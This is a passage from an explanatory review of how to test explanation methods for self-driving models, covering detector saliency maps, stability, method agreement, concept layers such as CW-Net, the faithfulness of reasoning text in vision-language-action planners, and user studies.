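The usual model correctly identified 95% of pituitary tumours, but its maps peaked on the tumour only 7% of the time. The maps may be wrong. However, earlier researchers had predicted the tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, so the maps could overlap poorly with the tumour and still accurately show what the model used.

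### One box, its class and its position

A detector's map has to explain the class and position of one particular box. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) describes an image in which the detector drew two boxes but only the left one contained a nodule. D-RISE produced a separate map for each box. The other methods in the comparison explained both boxes at once, so they could not be used to investigate the false one.

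If a box has the wrong label or position, D-RISE can compute one map for the detector's box and another for the correct one. The difference between them shows which regions supported the error. Petsiuk and colleagues used this comparison to trace an overlong box around an umbrella to the umbrella's handle. *DExT* (2022) computes maps for individual box coordinates. This could be useful in a car with a single camera, where the lower edge of a pedestrian's box often determines the estimated distance.

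*ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) benchmarked three explanation methods made for detectors. D-CLOSE is a masking method like D-RISE, but it divides the image into segments of several sizes. G-CAME computes a map from gradients and feature maps, then applies a Gaussian, a bell-shaped weight that suppresses areas far from the object. The table gives the three methods' results for YOLOX, a fast detector, on COCO.

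| | D-CLOSE | D-RISE | G-CAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion area minus deletion area | 0.881 | 0.769 | 0.644 |
| Pointing game | 87.9% | 86.6% | 94.3% |
| Energy inside the box | 35.5% | 18.5% | 67.2% |
| Seconds per image | 70 | 99 | 0.43 |

They repeated the comparison with Faster R-CNN and with a second dataset. In all four combinations of detector and dataset, G-CAME had the best overlap and the worst removal score. D-CLOSE had the best removal score each time, though once by only 0.676 to 0.672. A team choosing a method by overlap would therefore have picked the one that scored worst on faithfulness.

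G-CAME's Gaussian produces much of the method's overlap with objects, because it pushes the map towards the object whether or not the detector used anything else. If the detector relied on the stripes on the road, the Gaussian would fade them out. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless take the overlap as a sign that such methods are highly effective at finding the relevant regions. The removal scores may favour D-CLOSE and D-RISE, because these methods mask pixels much as the test does.

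The benchmark has no baseline for overlap, but its results allow a rough estimate of one. G-CAME put 67% of its energy inside the boxes, although the highest value in its maps was on average only 2.84 times the mean. If both figures describe the same maps, the boxes must have covered at least 16% of the image on average. A map with the same value everywhere would have scored at least 16%, so D-RISE's 18.5% was hardly better than such a map. D-RISE also scored 86.6% on the pointing game, so its maps probably peaked in the right place but spread most of their energy thinly over the rest of the image. Nguyen and colleagues name the missing baseline as a limitation and suggest scoring methods by how much they improve on one designed to fail.

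### When the detector misses the pedestrian

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs no bounding box to explain. The developer has to supply the box herself, so she can investigate a miss only if the frame is annotated or somebody has noticed the miss. She can count misses, including by group, without an explanation method, but she might need one to find their cause.

It helps to know at which step a detector lost an object. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traced this for two detectors on COCO. Faster R-CNN missed 29% of all objects and RetinaNet missed 33%. A predicted box counts as well placed if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

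| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box was well placed | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The detector shifted a well-placed box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| It classified all well-placed boxes as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| It gave a well-placed box the wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| It dropped a correct box in favour of a badly placed one with a higher score | 7.1% | 6.6% |

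So in most misses, the detector had a well-placed box but rejected it. These shares depend on the images. In pictures from robots exploring underground, 83% to 95% of misses fell into the background category. For objects held at unusual angles, the most common fault was the wrong class. A team would need to repeat the count on its own street frames.

When Petsiuk and colleagues gave D-RISE the true box of a missed backpack as its target, the map highlighted the straps. They suggest that in such cases the detector still extracts useful features but probably fails while processing them, for example when it filters out duplicate boxes. Miller and colleagues attribute only about 7% of misses to this filtering, so a low class score is a more likely cause. Researchers can use the detector's internal scores, but not the map, to distinguish between the two causes.

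A query like this can also produce a convincing map when the candidate boxes barely match the target. Plotting software usually rescales a map so that its highest value appears bright red, even if no matching score exceeded 0.02. The developer should record the matching scores and also query a box of the same size on an empty stretch of road. The woman's map explains nothing if the empty road produces a similar map with similar scores.

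According to Petsiuk and colleagues, gradient methods can't explain a missed object because they have no output to start from. *DExT* gets around this by starting from a candidate box close to the object. For one missed motorcycle, the map highlighted the tank and the right throttle, but the class score was 0.13, below the detector's threshold of 0.5. This approach works only if a candidate is nearby. RetinaNet evaluates 163,206 candidate boxes in a 640 by 480 image, so it nearly always has one. Faster R-CNN keeps 1,000, and for a fifth of its misses none was well placed.

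Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, look for the parts of the image that would bring the detection back. They divide the image into about 100 patches and build up a set $S$ one patch at a time, always adding the patch that most increases

$$F(S) = c(S) + 1 - c(\text{rest of the image})$$

Here $c$ is the overlap times class confidence of the best match to the true box when only the given patches are visible. A high $F$ means that the patches in $S$ are enough to detect the object and that the remaining ones are not. For missed objects, Chen and colleagues report insertion scores 37% higher than those of existing methods on COCO and 64% higher on a dataset with rarer objects. These gains are partly to be expected, because the search maximises $c(S)$ and insertion measures nearly the same thing. Their success rate,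 the share of missed objects that the detector finds when given only a limited set of patches, is more useful to a developer. If the detector finds the woman once the patches showing the van are left out, the van is a likely cause of the miss, and the developer can test this on other frames.

Engineers can also investigate misses without saliency maps. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserts generated objects at random places on the road and maps where the detector overlooks them. For the detector it examines most closely, an object's position seems to matter more than what the object is. A missed traffic sign usually still causes strong activity in the detector's feature maps, so *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) trains a second model to raise an alarm when it finds such activity where the detector has drawn no box. Engineers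 can judge this alarm by counting its errors, as they can with the monitor that compares saliency maps for traffic signs.

### Computing cost

With 5,000 masks and 20 milliseconds per run of the detector, D-RISE takes 100 seconds per image:

$$5{,}000 \times 0.02\ \text{s} = 100\ \text{s}$$

D-RISE uses one set of runs for all the boxes in a frame, so a crowded street takes no longer than an empty one. At this speed, 500 frames take about 14 hours. One hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames and would take 125 days, so a team can use D-RISE only on a sample. G-CAME, at 0.43 seconds per image, would finish the 500 frames in under four minutes. That is still too slow for a driver's display, because a car at 50 km/h travels about six metres in 0.43 seconds.

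The patch search of Chen and colleagues is slower still. With 100 patches, the first step tests 100 candidates, the next 99, and so on, for a total of 5,050. Each candidate needs two runs of the detector, one for the chosen patches and one for the rest, so one object takes 10,100 runs, or 202 seconds. Unlike D-RISE, the search has to start again for every object. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by working in phases. Each phase tests all the remaining patches once, discards those whose benefit is far below the best one's, and compares only a few promising patches in detail. With fixed settings for the phases, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of its square.

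Gu and colleagues also correct Chen and colleagues' claim that $F$ has diminishing returns, meaning that a patch adds less the more patches are already in the set. Diminishing returns would guarantee that the search finds a result close to the best possible. But $F(S)$ and $F$ of the remaining patches always add up to the same number, and a function with this property can only have diminishing returns if every patch contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. In a detector, a patch's contribution depends on the other patches, so the guarantee fails. The search may still find good explanations, but the evidence for this has to come from experiments.

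### Stability

An unstable map may be a fault of the explanation method, or it may correctly reflect a change in the detector's computation. To tell which, testers need to know whether the computation changed.

| What changed between the two maps | Did the computation change? | What a different map means |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random masks | No | Noise in the explanation method |
| Faint noise in the image, same boxes and scores | Perhaps | Either a fault in the method or a real change inside the detector |
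| The detector, after retraining | Yes | Possibly a correct report |

Running D-RISE twice on the same frame with different masks is the easiest of these tests. Suppose the weights of the masks have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the developer wants to compare the woman's head with the stripes. Each is visible in about 2,500 of the 5,000 masks, but only the masks that show one without the other affect the difference, about 1,250 for each. The standard error of the difference is therefore

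$$\frac{\sqrt{2 \times 1{,}250 \times 0.2^2}}{2{,}500} = 0.004$$

With the 2,000 masks used in *ODExAI*, it would be about 0.006. If the head scores 0.01 higher than the stripes, this is fairly good evidence with 5,000 masks but could easily be noise with 2,000.

The best-known attacks on saliency maps belong in the middle row of the table. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that changes too faint for people to notice could rearrange a saliency map without changing the classifier's label. In the same year, Dombrowski and colleagues altered images to make the map match a chosen target, with almost no effect on the output. They traced the problem to curvature. Where a network's output bends sharply as the input changes, a tiny change in the input can completely change the gradient's direction. To counter this, they smoothed the sharp bends in the network's activation functions, and later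 defences penalised curvature during training.

The attacks kept the network's output constant but changed its gradient, and a gradient map that shows this change is faithful to the gradient. The results therefore don't prove that the maps are wrong, although they are often cited as proof. They do show that the gradient at a single point is a poor summary of what a network relies on, and that someone with an interest in the outcome could manipulate the evidence. If engineers apply the smoothing defence only when computing the map, they are explaining a slightly different network from the one in the car.

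A small experiment on the pedestrian detector can settle whether a changed map is a fault. Suppose faint noise moves the red area from the woman's head to her legs, while the box and its score stay the same. The developer covers the head in both versions of the frame. If the score falls by 0.30 both times, the detector still relies on the head as much as before, and the map is unstable. If it falls by 0.30 in the original and by 0.05 in the noisy version, the detector relies less on the head in the noisy version, and the map reflected that change.

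Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always draws a blob at the centre of the box is perfectly stable. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore require an explanation method to give similar explanations for similar cases and distinct explanations for distinct ones. The 2018 randomisation test is one check of the second requirement, because a trained and a random network should not get the same map. A method that meets only the first can hide a weakness in the detector. If faint noise makes the woman's box disappear but her map stays the same, an engineer comparing the maps would not learn that the detection was fragile.

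### Agreement between methods

Explanation methods often disagree about the same output. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in 2022. The data scientists they interviewed regularly ran into it and had no principled way to resolve it, so many chose the method they preferred. Krishna and colleagues also measured the disagreement, for example by the share of top $k$ features that two methods have in common.

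This score needs a baseline too. With seven features, two random top-five lists share $5 \times 5 / 7 \approx 3.6$ features on average, an agreement of 71%. With 100 image regions, two random top-ten lists share only 10% of their regions on average.

Schuster and Boge propose making agreement a condition for trusting an explanation. If two methods have the same goal, their explanations $X(z)$ and $\hat{X}(z)$ of the same case $z$ should be close:

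$$d\big(X(z),\ \phi(\hat{X}(z))\big) < \varepsilon$$

The function $\phi$ converts one explanation into the form of the other, such as a list of SHAP values into an image overlay. The function $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable distance. The methods should also disagree when they explain clearly different cases, and each must pass the stability requirements on its own before anyone compares them.

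The proposal is purely conceptual and leaves the choice of $\phi$, $d$ and $\varepsilon$ to the user, who could set a tolerance that lets almost anything pass. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and that future studies need to measure how often consistent explanations are right. Models with planted shortcuts would suit such studies well. These models also show that Schuster and Boge are too pessimistic when they call consistency "in general the only available means" of making explanations more trustworthy.

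Agreement is valuable only if the methods make different mistakes. Suppose three methods each fail to reveal a reliance on stripes in 30% of cases. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it in only 2.7% of cases ($0.3^3$). If they always fail together for the same reason, all three will miss it in 30% of cases, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look more certain. D-RISE and D-CLOSE both hide random parts of the image, and methods related to Grad-CAM all depend on feature maps, so agreement within either family is weak evidence. Agreement between D-RISE and a gradient method is stronger evidence, though both could still favour the middle of the box.

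Two methods can also disagree and both be right, because they answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why a husky?" from "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "Why a dog?". For the woman on the crossing, a map for "Why a person?" might highlight her head and coat, while a map for "Why a person and not a cyclist?" might highlight the area around her legs, where a bicycle would be. The usual deletion test tracks the score of only one class, so it can't evaluate the second map. Elisha and colleagues instead remove the highlighted regions and measure how the gap between the two classes' scores changes. If the scores for person and cyclist go from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5, the map highlighted regions that led the model to favour person over cyclist.

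Before treating a disagreement as a fault, the developer should therefore check that both maps concern the same box, the same class and the same alternative. If they do and still conflict, she can cover the disputed region and a control patch, as in her test of the stripes. For 500 frames, this takes 1,500 runs including the original frames, or 30 seconds. Running a third method as a tiebreaker would take another 14 hours with D-RISE's 5,000 masks.

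## Testing explanations built from concepts or written in words

In some driving models, the decision passes through a concept layer, whose units have names such as "close to cyclist". Others write a sentence of reasoning before they output a path. Both kinds of explanation are much easier to read than a saliency map, but a unit may respond to something other than what its name suggests, and the path may have little to do with the sentence written before it.

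### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The best-known case for building the explanation into the model is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). By an interpretable model she means one whose form is restricted so that people can follow how it works, such as a short list of rules. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere. If it did, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. It must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
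2. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. A saliency map shows where a network looked but not what it did with that region. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look much alike.
3. Interpretable models need not be less accurate. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use.
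4. Nobody should therefore deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

The first premise is strongest against surrogate models, such as the random forest that Ponn and colleagues trained to predict a detector's failures. It is weaker against a finding like "painting out the stripes lowers the score by 0.30", which can be exactly true even if it leaves most of the detector unexplained.

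The third premise has the least support in perception. The rearrest data had a few columns with clear meanings, whereas a camera image has millions of pixel values, and no short rule about their brightness will find a pedestrian. Rudin's conclusion applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists, so it doesn't rule out a black-box detector that has no such alternative.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are patches from training images, and adds up the similarities. Such networks identified bird species almost as accurately as ordinary ones. But the network measures similarity with learned features, so two patches that look alike to a person may match for some other reason. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, found that even JPEG compression could mislead the matching. People can read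 the last step of such a model, but the step from pixels to features is as opaque as in an ordinary network. Models with concept layers also have a readable last step that depends on an opaque one.

### How CW-Net works

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) is a concept layer that has run in a real car. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional first described it in a preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final version on 2 September 2026. It explains the planner, not the detector. The method has four steps:

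1. Engineers freeze a trained planner, so that its weights no longer change. It still turns each scene into an internal summary, a long list of numbers.
2. They train a concept classifier to convert this summary into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The training data contained 130 million labelled examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.
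3. They replace the planner's last stage with a new reward layer. This layer scores the possible paths using the concept outputs, and it learns to imitate the original planner's choices.
4. In the car, the planner selects the path with the highest score, and a display shows the concept scores.

Tomov (2026), a co-author at Motional, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the difference in driving performance was below 1% in benchmark tests. Even with a small average difference, the two versions could choose differently in individual scenes, because the reward layer is new. MIT News describes the original model as unaltered, but this is true only of the frozen part. CW-Net's concepts explain the planner with the new layer, so that version must drive the car for the explanations to apply.

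### The road tests

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data. This experiment ruled out the driver's explanation but didn't confirm the display's, since the planner could have been reacting to something else at that spot.

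In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The driver took this to mean that the planner had noticed the cyclist, but became more cautious after seeing that the cyclist concept scored low. Later analysis showed that this caution was justified, because the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist and a separate rule-based safety system had braked each time.

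The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* adds, from the *Nature* paper, that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not set up this experimental planner to receive data about cyclists. MIT News writes instead that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, which could lead an engineer to try to repair the wrong part of the system.

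Another test, with a parked car, used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier runs alongside the planner and has no influence on the path, according to the preprint. The concepts shown were therefore a post hoc explanation, so the argument that they must have caused the decision doesn't apply.

### What the human studies add

The published paper reports two online studies. One asked nine Motional experts and 30 other people to predict what the car would do. The other compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and analysed data from 99 participants who passed attention checks. The explanations improved people's predictions in both studies, including predictions of surprising events in the larger one. The preprint reported 120 participants and a very large effect (1.58 standard deviations), so anyone citing the research should check which version a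 figure comes from.

These results provide little evidence about faithfulness. In the 99-participant study, a person was driving the car in the public-road recordings, so the concepts did not affect how it moved. They may have helped simply by pointing out something relevant in the traffic. In a fourth driving case, which the preprint describes but the team dropped, the explanation swayed participants even though the displayed concept had not caused the car's behaviour. The Rundown notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that nobody has shown that the display reduces crashes.

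### How far "causally faithful" goes

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". This is a fair description of the link between the concept units and the planned path, because the reward layer has to use the units. An engineer could also test this link directly in the cone scene by setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and scoring the paths again. If the planner then selected a path that didn't stop, that unit was responsible for the original stop.

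This wouldn't tell her what the unit represents. The preprint reports 23% precision and 77% recall for the concept classifier, so the classifier found most of the concepts that were present, but roughly three in four of its flags were wrong. A wrong flag looks the same on the display whether the classifier misread the planner's summary or the summary itself contained the mistake, as Tomov believes happened at the cone. In the second case, the flag accurately reflects an error in the planner.

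The cyclist test is similarly ambiguous. In the preprint, the classifier's F1 score for bicycles was 0.00, meaning that it never correctly flagged one. If the planner's summary contains nothing about cyclists, we would expect this result, and the low score on the display was accurate. But a poorly trained classifier would have shown the same low score for a planner that handled cyclists well. The team could distinguish these cases by adding a cyclist to the planner's input data and checking whether its chosen path changes.

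The claim is weakest when applied to the whole car. In the cyclist test Tomov describes, a safety system outside the planner triggered the braking, even though he writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. An investigator with only the concept scores would find no reason for the stop. She would also need the path the planner chose, the path the car followed, and a record of every time the safety system intervened.

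### Leakage through a concept layer

Even a unit with the right name and the right value can hide a shortcut. This happens through leakage, which means that concept outputs carry information beyond the concepts they stand for. Suppose a concept layer has a unit for "pedestrian ahead", with values between 0 and 1. When a pedestrian is on a zebra crossing, the unit outputs 0.95, and when she is elsewhere, it outputs 0.85. A person reading the display would take both values to mean that there is a pedestrian. But the next layer can learn to use the difference, for example with

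$$\text{braking score} = 10 \times (c - 0.9)$$

where $c$ is the unit's value and the car brakes if the score is positive. The score is +0.5 on the crossing and −0.5 elsewhere. The car brakes only where there are stripes, although the decision passes through a unit that correctly indicates a pedestrian both times.

A developer can expose this by setting the unit to exactly 1 in every frame with a pedestrian. This matches what the display already showed, so it shouldn't change any decisions. In this example, the car would now also brake for pedestrians away from crossings, which shows that the small difference was affecting its decisions. Using only frames with pedestrians, she can also train a simple classifier to predict from the concept outputs whether the frame contains stripes. If it does much better than chance, the outputs carry information about the stripes, though she still has to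 test whether the reward layer uses it.

Rounding every unit to 0 or 1 would fix this example, but not the general problem. Twenty rounded units can form about a million patterns, and wrong flags on unrelated units can carry hidden information. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that the natural remedies did not fully work. Leakage is especially worth checking for in CW-Net because its reward layer imitates the original planner so closely. This close match may mean that the named concepts are all that good driving requires, or that the layer gets the rest of its information through small differences in their scores.

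### Driving models that write reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write text and output a path. A language model writes one sentence, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane", and a second component generates the path from the language model's internal state. That state depends on the images as well as the sentence, so the images can affect the path independently of the sentence.

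Testing whether a reasoning trace explains a path requires two experiments. In one, the tester changes the stated reason, keeps the images the same, and checks whether the path changes. In the other, she changes the scene and checks whether the path and the text change together. An earlier study, *More than Meets the Eye?* by Xurui Song and colleagues (2025), changed the training instead. It compared driving models trained with and without reasoning text and found that planning could remain strong without it. This suggests that the text isn't necessary for good driving, but a model that does write reasons might still use them.

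### Changing the stated reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran the first experiment on four models and the second on three of them. For the first, they let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model generate a new path from the edited version. Any change of wording might move the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

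$$\Delta = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between the new path and the original one. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the difference of 0.6 metres is the effect of the changed meaning. A comparison test measured how far the path moved when the cameras were blanked. The table gives averages in metres. ORION's results come from a different dataset.

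| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Deleting the text changed the paths of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length also changed their paths more than most of the rewritten decisions did. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to changes in meaning but hardly at all to deletion.

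Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak, partly because the largest effect of changing the text's meaning was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. This comparison sets too high a standard for Alpamayo-1.5. Any planner needs the cameras to see where the road goes, while changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" should move the path by only a metre or two. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.09 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. These distances don't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for.

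In a separate test, Manalu and colleagues compared the direction stated in the unedited text with the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. The measure may account for some of the mismatches, because a car that nudges left around a van on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started. But bends alone do not easily explain the median difference of only 0.01 metres between Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths.

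AutoVLA's result shows why agreement between text and path is not enough to show that the text influences the path. Its text nearly always named the correct direction, yet rewriting the decision in the text had a fairly small effect on the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left without either causing the other.

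In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with texts that called for incompatible actions, and the path stayed the same. This seems to contradict the finding that the meaning of the reasoning affects the path, but they tested only one scene, while Manalu and colleagues used a validation set of 349 driving events in the model's own input format. An average effect of half a metre is compatible with no effect in some scenes, so the larger study is the better guide.

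Editing the text can also make the safer planner fail the faithfulness test. Suppose the camera shows a woman on the crossing, and a tester changes "A person is on the crossing, so the car should yield" to "The crossing is empty, so the car should continue". A planner that braked anyway would fail, even though following the edited text would mean driving at her. The edited text also contradicts the image, and this mismatch may be as far from the model's training data as a grey patch is from a detector's. A better test would use scenes in which both actions are safe, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and would score the direction of the change as well as its size.

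### Changing what is in the scene

In their other experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that the text had named as the reason. They tested 157 such objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The object had to disappear from every camera view and every frame, along with its shadow and reflections, because leftover tail-light glare could still indicate a vehicle. Five people rated the results of three editing programs. The best program scored 4.61 out of 5, and the next best scored 3.65.

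When the models ran again on the edited images, none still mentioned the missing object. The text therefore depends on the images, but the path didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed nearly the same.

This experiment can't find causes that the text leaves out, because it removes only objects that the text names. Suppose the planner brakes for the woman only when there are stripes under her feet. If the tester erases her, the sentence about her disappears and the car drives on, so the trace passes. To catch the omission, the tester has to change other parts of the scene and look for changes in the path that the text doesn't account for:

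| Change to the scene | Path | Text | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the woman | Drives on | No longer mentions her | The text reflects this cause |
| Paint out the stripes | Drives on | Still gives only the woman as the reason to yield | The text omits a cause and contradicts the path |
| Paint out a patch of plain road | Still yields | Unchanged | The editing itself had no effect |

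Adding an object realistically is harder, but it tests the situations that matter most for safety. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used Google's Gemini model to insert hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist into 66 German street scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 responded appropriately in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its path in 15.4%. It did both, and gave the right reason for the action, in only 4.6%. When a cyclist was added to one scene, the model wrote that the car would yield, but its path had the car steer without slowing down.

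Foutter and colleagues trained their own planner to be more consistent, and report that it did 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo-1.5 on the joint measure. The percentages work out to five scenes against three, so this advantage could easily be luck. Gemini supplied the labels for training their planner and also judged the responses, which may favour their planner. They treat the results as a rough indication, because none of the models had seen AI-generated images in training.

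### Why a consistent trace may still be unfaithful

For training, Foutter and colleagues divided each trace into a scene description, a justification and a short decision such as "yield". They trained a second model to check whether these parts agreed with one another, with the image and with the path. With training on path accuracy alone, 43% of traces on German roads were fully consistent. Using the results of these checks as a reward raised this to 61%, while the average path error rose only from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

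The paper acknowledges that a consistent trace can still be a rationalisation, as AutoVLA's results illustrate. It also claims to prove that a faithful model always produces consistent traces. The proof assumes that if one step causes the next, the two also agree in meaning. A model that reliably steered right whenever its text read "left" would break this assumption, because the text would control the path but misinform anyone who read it. The paper's definition of faithfulness is also too strict for driving, because it requires the path to depend only on the short decision. A decision such as "yield" doesn't specify where the lane runs, so a usable planner has to use the image again.

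Good driving doesn't show that a model's stated reasons are sound, either. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare 200 pairs of Alpamayo outputs and found that reinforcement learning had often improved the path even where the text was unchanged or worse. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in street scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with path error ($r = -0.1$). But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, so a moderate correlation in either direction is possible. A correlation across models also can't show whether any one model uses its own text.

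Some developers now have driving models reason in hidden states instead of words, because writing the reasoning out takes too long for real-time driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, warns that a faster model may keep the performance gained from training on reasoning traces without keeping their faithfulness. Testers of such a model have no written reasoning to edit. They can still change the scene and see how the path responds, but results from the slower version that wrote out its reasons don't automatically apply to the faster version used in the car.

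## Testing whether people decide better with the explanation

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. A safety driver, for example, may finish reading a correct explanation two seconds too late to act on it. To find out whether an explanation helps, a team has to give it to people and measure what they decide.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is. The table applies these levels to the pedestrian detector.

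| Level | Example | What it can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded: no people, only a formal measure | A deletion test | A user study, but only if earlier user studies showed that the measure predicts usefulness |
| Human-grounded: people on a simplified task | Online volunteers predict which pedestrians the detector will miss | A first round of expensive trials with experts |
| Application-grounded: real users on the real task | The company's developers decide which detectors to retrain | Both other levels as evidence of usefulness, but only for this task |

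The condition in the first row has mostly not held for saliency maps. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) found that deletion scores did not predict which methods helped people. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found almost no correlation between a map's overlap with the object and people's confidence in the prediction. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and concluded that automated scores typically diverge from the results with people. A team can still use a removal test to reject a method, but a good score doesn't show that the maps are useful.

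Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept tests without people when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical. For example, it would be unethical to test an unproven display on a driver in traffic. Simplified tasks are often affordable. Kim and colleagues spent $70 on one study with 50 online participants, and they name the time and expertise needed to design a study as the real obstacles.

### What to measure

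A study can measure four outcomes:

- **Predicting the model.** Participants study some outputs with explanations, then predict the model's outputs for new images. The new images should come without explanations, because a map may give away the answer.
- **Catching errors.** The study records how often people reject wrong outputs and how often they accept right ones.
- **Response time.** The slowest responses matter as well as the average. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made decision times longer and more variable without improving accuracy.
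- **Workload.** The usual questionnaire, NASA-TLX, has six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration.

Explanations don't always add to the workload. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study with 213 participants, average mental demand fell from 64.1 in the baseline phase to 59.4 with explanations in the form of rules. If the baseline phase came first, as its name suggests, practice may account for part of the drop.

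Stated trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes for testing whether people decide better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they used its explanations. The correlation was 0.26, so stated reliance accounted for only about 7% of the variation in use. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy people more than no explanation.

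In Kim and colleagues' study, participants rated their understanding of an explanation method at an average of 3.8 after the task, where 4 meant "good". After they learned their scores, the average fell to 3.5. They still preferred models with explanations, and for high-risk uses such as driving, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 10.9% more accurate.

### Equal accuracy, more accepted errors

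Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs, each stating whether a frame contains a pedestrian, and 80 are right. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting an output leads to a correct decision if the output was wrong and an error if it was right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
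|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 10 | 6 |
| **Correct decisions** | **82** | **82** |
| Right outputs rejected | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 14 |

Accuracy stays at 82%, but the reviewer accepts 40% more wrong outputs. If a study reported only accuracy, readers would conclude that the explanations made no difference. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, total harm rises by a third, from 108 units to 144.

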